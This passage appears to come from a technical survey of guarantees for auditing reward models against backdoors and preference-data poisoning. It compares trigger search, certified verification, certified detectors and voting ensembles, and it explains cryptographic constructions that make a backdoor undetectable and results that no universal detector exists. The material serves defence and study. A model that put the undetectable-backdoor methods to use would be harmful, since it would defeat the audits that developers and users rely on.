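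Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test queries to predict how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model shows a given behaviour, which is often small but not zero. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. That gives 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) for 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

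For a reward model, an auditor could use score differences instead of probabilities to estimate how close the worst of many pairs would come to a reversal. This might predict ordinary failures quite well, but the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model. If a reward model behaves normally until it sees a trigger, its scores on prompts without the trigger probably don't drift towards the attacker's behaviour, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

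### Checking every one-token trigger

Checking every trigger in a set removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling them. Christian and colleagues scored every one-token answer to a question, so they know for certain which one a given model scores highest, but only for that question and that length. For a prompt trigger, the auditor can test every token but has to sample the prompts.

Suppose the auditor collects 20 prompts with two responses each, all of which the reward model ranks correctly. The auditor appends each of 32,000 tokens to every prompt and flags any token that reverses the ranking of at least half of the pairs. This takes 1.28 million scores, or about a minute at 20,000 a second. If there is a one-token trigger that works at the end of the prompt, favours the suspected behaviour and reverses at least 80% of such pairs in general, the check is guaranteed to miss it at most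 0.06% of the time, because that is the greatest chance that it reverses fewer than ten of the 20 pairs.

Each of those conditions leaves out real attacks. SUDO was well above the 80% limit at 10% poisoning, but at 0.5% it may have reversed only 43% of the correctly ranked pairs. Like any search over single tokens, the check would also miss trigger phrases, and the auditor would have to repeat it for other positions and behaviours. The guarantee covers only missed triggers, so the auditor would still have to work out which flagged tokens are harmless.

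### Ruling out many triggers at once

Longer triggers are too numerous to test individually, but a single mathematical proof can cover a huge number of them. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) does this for small networks that recognise handwritten digits, where the trigger is a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. With 256 levels of grey and 676 possible positions on the image, there are 3.2 × 10²⁴ such triggers, almost 100 times the number of five-token strings.

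The method keeps an image fixed except for the nine pixels under the patch, which may take any value from black to white. It then calculates, layer by layer, upper and lower limits on each of the network's outputs. Suppose the target label is 7. If the output for 7 can never exceed 2.1 and the output for 3 can never fall below 2.5, no patch at that position can make the network classify the image as 7. The calculated limits are wider than the true ones, so the proof sometimes fails even when no trigger exists, but a successful proof holds for every possible patch at that position.

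Real triggers don't work on every image, so Pham and Sun add a statistical step. A patch that works on 90% of images has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of working on all five of a random set of five images. If such a patch existed, at least 59% of these sets would have a patch that works on all five images. The method draws one set after another and tries to prove for each that no patch works on all five. In their example, 95 sets were enough to rule out a 90% trigger for the label 0, with the error rates set at 1%.

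They collected 51 networks, all trained on clean data. Most had three to five layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the largest had three layers of 1,024. In the first experiment, they used a fixed set of up to 100 images and tried to prove that no patch could move all of them to the target label. The proof succeeded for 455 of the 510 combinations of network and label. This result is weak because it doesn't rule out a patch that works on 99 of 100 images.

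The stronger test took so much computation that Pham and Sun ran it on only six of the small networks. With sets of five images, it ruled out triggers with a 90% success rate for all ten labels on three networks and for nine labels on a fourth. These four networks took between half an hour and eight hours each. When they lowered the required success rate to 80% on another network, the method found working patches for two labels, although nobody had poisoned that network. As with trigger inversion, an auditor can't tell from a failed check whether someone planted a trigger.

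Extending this to a reward model would be difficult. The computation grows with the cube of the layer width, so going from 1,024 neurons to the 4,096 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model multiplies it by 64, before counting the extra layers and the attention mechanism. Tokens also don't vary continuously as shades of grey do. A proof could cover every token by covering a continuous region that contains all the token vectors, but that region would also contain vectors that match no token. Tiwari and colleagues found that one such vector could raise a reward model's score substantially, so the proof would probably fail even on a clean model. Finally, the method assumes that the same patch appears in the same place on every image, which excludes triggers such as a topic or a tone of voice.

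### A detector that must catch certain triggers

In *CBD* (certified backdoor detector), Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) prove a guarantee for a detector rather than for a particular model. CBD also works on image classifiers, and relies on the observation that a practical trigger has to survive some noise, such as blur from a camera. If noisy versions of a triggered image still get the target label, and the trigger changes the image only slightly, then noisy versions of the original image should also get the target label unusually often.

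The detector takes one image from each class, makes many copies with random noise added, and records the share of copies that the classifier assigns to each label. It averages each label's share over the images and keeps the largest average. With four classes, A to D, a clean classifier mostly gives noisy images their original label, so each label averages about 25%. A classifier poisoned to favour D might assign that label to 40% of the noisy images from each of A, B and C, and to all of those from D, so D averages (3 × 40% + 100%) / 4 = 55%.

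To decide what is too high, the auditor trains up to 100 clean classifiers on a small clean dataset and sets a threshold *s* from their values. Xiang and colleagues prove that the detector finds the backdoor if

$$\Delta < \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(s)\right]$$

where Δ is the size of the change the trigger makes to an image, σ is the amount of noise, and π is the share of noisy triggered images that still get the target label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With σ = 1 and a threshold of 50%, the guarantee covers a trigger with π = 90% up to a size of 1.28. If noise disrupts the trigger more often and π is only 60%, the limit falls to 0.25.

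In the main experiment, the triggers were random patterns with a size of at most 0.75. That is roughly a change of 0.075 in each of 100 pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Every attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

| Dataset | Attacks detected | Detection guaranteed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 0% |
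| Small photographs, 10 classes | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 72% | 40% | 10% |

At its most sensitive setting, the detector found 89% of attacks on average across three better-known types of trigger on the first three datasets, but the guarantee covered only about 61%. When the trigger was a small square added to traffic signs, the guarantee covered 15%, because the square changes the image too much. At the same setting, the detector also flagged 25% of clean models on the ten-class photographs.

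An auditor can't check the inequality for an unknown trigger. If the detector raises no alarm, the auditor knows only that any backdoor of the assumed kind, with one trigger and one target class, has a trigger larger or more sensitive to noise than the inequality allows. Xiang and colleagues argue that triggers sensitive to noise are less of a threat because a user can disrupt them. They tested this on WaNet, an attack that distorts each image slightly and differently, and that their detector can't reliably find. Adding noise to the input and taking a majority vote sharply reduced the attack's success, with little loss of accuracy on normal images.

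The guarantee doesn't apply to reward models, which have no classes and take text as input, where replacing even one word is a large change. But the idea of disrupting fragile triggers might still be useful. If an auditor deletes each token of a prompt with a probability of 20% before scoring, a five-token trigger stays intact only 33% of the time. This could weaken a trigger that the attacker had narrowed with negative examples so that only the full phrase works. It would do little against triggers such as anger or a topic, which are spread throughout the prompt, and it might also make normal rankings less accurate.

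### Limiting the damage from a few poisoned pairs

A developer who controls training can get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the trigger. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each part, and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so an attacker who adds one example affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

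Applied to preference data, each part would train a small reward model, and each reward model would vote for the response it scores higher. Suppose there are 1,001 reward models, and they prefer response A to response B by 800 votes to 201. Each added pair can move one vote from A to B, which narrows the lead by two. After 299 changed votes, A would still win by 501 to 500, and only the 300th would reverse the result. In general, for an odd number of models, the vote tolerates

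$$\left\lfloor \frac{\text{votes for A} - \text{votes for B}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changed votes, where the brackets mean rounding down. Turned around, this tells the auditor that no attack with 299 or fewer added pairs can have decided the vote in A's favour.

This argument doesn't depend on the attacker's target. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the attacker is targeting prompts that contain SUDO, an angry remark or the name of a drinks company. Each certificate would still hold if the attacker used the same 299 pairs against every comparison at once. In a dataset of 42,000 pairs, 299 is 0.7%, slightly more than the 0.5% that was enough to compromise the reward model in the SUDO experiments.

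Swapping the labels of an existing pair amounts to deleting one example and adding another. The two could fall into different parts, so one relabelled pair could affect two votes, and the limit would then be 149 relabelled pairs. The developer can avoid this by assigning pairs to parts according to the prompt and the two responses in alphabetical order, ignoring the label. A relabelled pair then stays in the same part and affects only one vote.

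The drawback is that 1,001 models have to share the data. With 42,000 pairs, each model trains on about 42. Using fewer models gives each one more data but lowers the number of pairs that the vote can tolerate:

| Reward models | Pairs per model | Vote | Added pairs tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3,818 | 9 to 2 | 3 |
| 101 | 416 | 81 to 20 | 30 |
| 1,001 | 42 | 800 to 201 | 299 |
| 1,001 | 42 | 551 to 450 | 50 |

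The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it for many comparisons. Models trained on only 42 pairs would presumably be less accurate than one trained on the whole dataset, and they would disagree with each other more often. In Levine and Feizi's results, the strength of the guarantee depended heavily on the task. For at least half of the test images, their method could guarantee the answer against more than 500 added examples when classifying handwritten digits, but against only nine when classifying small photographs. These datasets have 60,000 and 50,000 training images, so the limits are about 0.8% and 0.02% of the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a later method in the same line of work.

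The certificate shows only that a few poisoned pairs didn't change the winner. The winner could still be wrong, because 800 unpoisoned models can share a mistake. All 1,001 models would also share a base model, so if an attacker had poisoned it, every vote could be wrong and the certificate would offer no protection.

Votes also don't work for every way of training a chatbot, because PPO needs a score for each answer, while best-of-N needs only a ranking. For PPO, a developer could have each model compute the score difference between an answer and a fixed reference answer, then take the median of those differences. With 1,001 models, the median is the 501st value when they are sorted. An attacker who controls 50 of the models can move it no further than the 451st or the 551st of the original values. This limit is useful if the models roughly agree, but it gets looser as their values spread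 out.

Each comparison would take 2,002 scores instead of two. At 20,000 scores a second, the developer could make only about ten comparisons a second, which would slow RLHF considerably. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a reward model already trained in the normal way. An auditor with the preference data could train the small models afterwards and look for comparisons on which the suspect model contradicts a large majority of them. But some contradictions would arise only because the small models lacked data, and the auditor would still have to find prompts that contain the trigger.

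### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What it covers | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests without a failure | The failure rate on inputs from the sampled source, up to about 3/*n* | Independent tests, a clear definition of failure, and no attacker choosing the inputs | *n* tests |
| Testing every token | One-token triggers at a chosen position that reverse at least 80% of pairs | The auditor suspects the right behaviour and samples representative prompts | 1.28 million scores per behaviour and position |
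| Proof for all patches, Pham and Sun | Every 3 × 3 patch that works on at least 90% of images, for a given target label | A small image classifier, and the same patch in the same place on every image | Half an hour to eight hours for each of the four networks with the best results |
| Certified detector, Xiang and colleagues | Small triggers that survive noise | An image classifier, one trigger and one target class, and some clean images | 10 to 100 extra classifiers, and false alarms on up to a quarter of clean models |
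| Voting by separately trained models, Levine and Feizi | Any target, as long as the number of poisoned examples stays below the limit for that vote | The developer controls the training, and the base model is clean | Very little data per model, and one forward pass per model for every score |

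## Proofs that some implanted behaviour cannot be found

No audit can guarantee that a full-size reward model is free of triggers if the attacker trained it, because the attacker can use cryptography to implant a trigger that no feasible search will find. The proofs are weaker for an attacker who can only add or relabel preference pairs and must rely on what ordinary training learns. They show that every detector fails against some attack, but a detector may still work against the attacks people actually use.

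### A trigger that only the attacker can write

A digital signature proves who wrote a message. The signer has a secret key that produces a signature for any message, and publishes a public key that anyone can use to check a signature. Having the public key, or thousands of signed messages, doesn't help anyone else sign a new one.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor. The attacker is a company that trains a model for a client. The model reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. It gives its normal output unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives whatever output the attacker wants. With the secret key, the attacker can activate the backdoor on any input by changing a small part of it.

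"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that if secure signature schemes exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor in the model produced by any training procedure, and an auditor who only submits inputs and reads outputs can't tell the backdoored model from the original. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an auditor who found such an input would have forged a signature. Secure signature schemes exist if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, which most of modern cryptography assumes.

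A search can't build up a signature piece by piece, as it sometimes can with a rare string, because a signature with one wrong digit is as invalid as a random one. Even an auditor who has the weights can't feasibly find an input on which the models differ, so trigger inversion would fail however good the optimizer was. But that auditor might notice the signature check in the network, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. The auditor would then know, even without seeing the backdoor work, that someone had tampered with the model.

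Further training may not remove an implanted behaviour either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to modify any network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes its weights. However, a model that can't learn anything new would look suspicious.

The theorem extends to real-valued scores. Its proof is written for models that output a number between −1 and 1, and a valid signature sets the output to −1 or 1. If the signature were in the prompt, both responses would get the same extreme score, so an attacker would probably prefer to reverse the score difference, as SUDO does. The same argument would also cover this reversal, because the argument doesn't depend on what the model does after accepting a signature.

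A developer who downloads a finished reward model from a stranger is therefore fully exposed to this problem. A developer who trains a reward model on downloaded preference pairs probably isn't, because ordinary training would have to learn the signature check from examples, and the theorem gives no reason to think it would. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) builds on the same idea for attacks and for defences such as watermarking, but its backdoors are also planted deliberately.

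### When the auditor sees the weights

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that hiding a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights is strictly harder than hiding it from one who can only run queries, because an auditor with the weights can run the same queries and also inspect the network. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be hidden from an auditor with the weights, but for a much narrower class of models. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while training sets only the weights of the output layer.

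The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure exactly but tampers with the random number generator, so that it draws from a slightly different distribution containing a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional grids, which cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. An auditor therefore can't detect the backdoor, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

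Adding the secret pattern to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature, and therefore of the output. The theorem is about classifiers, but the flip also applies to the score the network computes before choosing a class. A reward model built this way would therefore reverse its rankings when both inputs carried the pattern, much as the SUDO model does. Seeing the score instead of the class would not help the auditor in the theorem, who already has all the weights. However, anyone who sees the same input with and without the pattern can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern and use the backdoor too.

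*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies two limits of its proof, and both matter for real reward models. The proof does not address how a hidden signal passes through many layers, which real reward models have. It also defines clean weights using a known random distribution, but training changes a reward model's weights, and nobody has a comparable description of the weights of a clean one.

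*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tries to close these gaps. It starts from matrices of random numbers and extends the backdoor to deep networks. "Statistically undetectable" means that an auditor could hardly distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, even with unlimited computing power.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the earlier method to modern image classifiers, including transformers. On a standard set of small photographs, one backdoored network classified 93% of ships with the trigger as trucks, against 33% for a clean network. The backdoored network's accuracy on ordinary images was 91%, against 94% for the clean one. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect might notice that drop, which a perfectly undetectable backdoor would not cause. On images of blood cells, accuracy stayed at 98%.

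*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also describes work by Kalavasis and others that covers arbitrary neural networks and language models. Their method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a rewritten version came from. This technique is still impractical.

Goldwasser and colleagues study attackers who control the training or its random numbers, and doubt that poisoned data alone could produce a backdoor that someone with the weights could not detect. Their reason is that known statistical defences can find the traces that poisoning leaves.

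### No detector for every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker closer to a preference poisoner, one who replaces part of the training data and leaves the training to someone else. Given the trained model and some clean examples, a detector must decide whether the data were poisoned. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, so guessing is wrong half the time.

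If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is provably a clean data source and an attack on which the detector does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector also gets the training data and an exact description of the clean source.

Suppose clean training data are drawn at random from a million equally likely examples, but an attacker secretly picks 1,000 of them and draws all the training data from those. The two sources are very different, yet ten draws from either will usually be ten different, normal examples. An auditor who doesn't know which 1,000 the attacker picked can only look for repeats. Ten draws from the 1,000 include a repeat about 4% of the time, while 100 draws almost always do. If the auditor knew which 1,000 were picked, a single draw would usually be enough to identify the source.

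For a finite number of possible examples $|X|$, the bound proved by Pichler and colleagues is approximately

$$N \ge \sqrt{\beta\,|X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where *N* is the number of training examples, α is the error rate the auditor will accept, and β is how much the clean and poisoned sources may overlap. In the example above, β is 0.001, so an error rate of 10% requires at least 40 training examples. With the same α and β, Pichler and colleagues get these minimums for real datasets:

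| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2 million | tens |
| Adult (census records) | 7 × 10²¹ | more than 10⁹ |
| Handwritten digits | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | more than 10⁹⁴² |
| Small photographs | 10⁷³⁹⁸ | more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

By the same formula, preference pairs of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would require about 10⁶⁷⁴ pairs. The proof doesn't depend on what the trained model outputs, so it applies to reward models as well as classifiers.

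The theorem is weaker than these numbers suggest, because the attack may depend on the detector. In one illustration, the detector projects the data onto a single direction and checks whether the result looks normal. The attacker reverses the labels of half the examples and shifts them in a way that leaves the projection unchanged, so the detector finds nothing. A detector that used another direction might well have caught the attack. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a single attack can evade every detector, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can succeed in specific settings. They call the design of universal detectors "an exercise in futility" and conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attack or the data.

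The theorem also counts any replacement data that is different enough as an attack, whether or not the trained model misbehaves. The attacker in the million-example case used only normal examples, and the resulting model might be harmless. A preference poisoner has to make the model favour a chosen behaviour, which restricts the data they can use. It is still an open question how much this restriction helps an auditor, and the answer matters more in practice than the impossibility of universal detection.

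### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An auditor who examines a model in advance has to find the trigger. Someone who monitors the model in use only has to judge the inputs that arrive, which can be much easier. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this second task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a normal yes-or-no function from some class of functions.
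2. A random draw from the source picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the normal function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can see exactly how the function works, but defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. Suppose the class contains functions that answer "yes" to exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that answers "yes" only to the trigger, then replace it with one that answers "yes" only to some other random input. Whether or not the function had been poisoned, the defender would almost always see a function with one arbitrary exception and an unrelated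 input to which it answers "no".

How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the functions that answer "yes" to every number above some cut-off have VC dimension 1. They can give either answer to a single number, such as 5, but given two numbers, such as 3 and 7, they cannot answer "yes" to the smaller and "no" to the larger. Functions that answer "yes" only inside an interval have VC dimension 2.

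Christiano and colleagues prove that with unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender can be nearly certain if the altered share ε is much smaller than 1/VC. If it is much larger, the defender may be able to do no better than guess.

The winning strategy resembles voting by separately trained models. The defender draws many random samples of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and learns a new function from each sample. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on an input, the defender flags that input. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample can contain 200,000 inputs with less than a one-in-five chance of including an altered one. With enough samples, the defender is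 wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

A reward model with billions of parameters could easily have a VC dimension in the billions, so the guarantee would apply only to triggers that affect far less than a billionth of inputs. A random five-token string might be rare enough, but the word "How" or the topic of AI would not. The strategy also takes exponential time in general, although it is fast for classes of functions that are easy to learn.

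Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence exists for the class of all programs of manageable size if secure obfuscation is possible. Their attacker again builds the function deliberately, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction. However, they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense, which might also make a trigger hard to detect. They add that a defender with the training data might be able to identify the trigger despite any obfuscation. This is encouraging for auditors of reward models, who often have the preference data.

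The theorem is about yes-or-no functions. Christiano and colleagues suggest a version for real-valued functions, in which the average squared change must be at most ε and the output on the trigger must change by at least 1, but they don't prove it. An auditor can still apply the original theorem directly by treating a comparison as a single function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns whether the first response wins.

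A developer could use this approach during RLHF. A chatbot is unlikely to learn a trigger from a poisoned reward model unless some of its training prompts contain the trigger or something similar. The developer could compare the reward model's ranking on each training prompt with the vote of several small reward models, without searching for the trigger. But the theorem wouldn't guarantee success, because a preference poisoner chooses the trigger instead of receiving a random one. SUDO is attractive to an attacker because ordinary prompts don't contain it.

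### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60 (77) and 25 − 60 (−35, which becomes 65). The user then asks for 77 + 65 (142, which becomes 42). Tampering with the answer to 17 + 25 would achieve nothing, because the program never receives that question. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result.

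The same approach works for models with real-valued outputs if the correct outputs are close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the suspect input, gets the model's scores for them, and extrapolates from those scores to the suspect input. If the points lie 2 and 3 units to one side of the suspect input and score 1.4 and 1.6, the corrected score is 1.0, even if the model gives the suspect input a score of 9. The defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the corrected scores. The method requires neither the weights nor labelled examples. It also allows the attacker to choose the suspect input, which the game of Christiano and colleagues does not.

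However, the method relies on strong assumptions about the task. The correct outputs must be close to a linear function or a polynomial, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a known region. A related method for binary inputs requires the correct answers to depend mainly on a limited number of bit patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The model must also be accurate on most inputs. The defender can check this accuracy with a few clean examples but largely has to assume that the task has the required structure.

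Errors also grow with the number of input dimensions. To guarantee a corrected score to within δ in *n* dimensions, the basic linear method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 4,096 dimensions and a δ of half a point, the model must be accurate to within about six millionths of a point. An improved version amplifies errors less, but it assumes that the noise in the correct labels is harmless.

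Human preferences over text don't have the required structure. Prompts aren't spread evenly over any region, a point halfway between two prompts usually isn't a prompt, and there is no reason to expect people's judgements to be linear in the tokens. Many reward models compute their final score as a linear function of the network's internal state, but extending a line in that space wouldn't help. If the poisoning affected the earlier layers, the internal state would already contain its effect, and extending the line would give the poisoned score again.

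A defender also gains nothing by replacing a suspect comparison between responses A and C with two comparisons through a random response B. When A's lead over B is added to B's lead over C, B's score cancels out, leaving exactly the lead that the poisoned model gave A over C.
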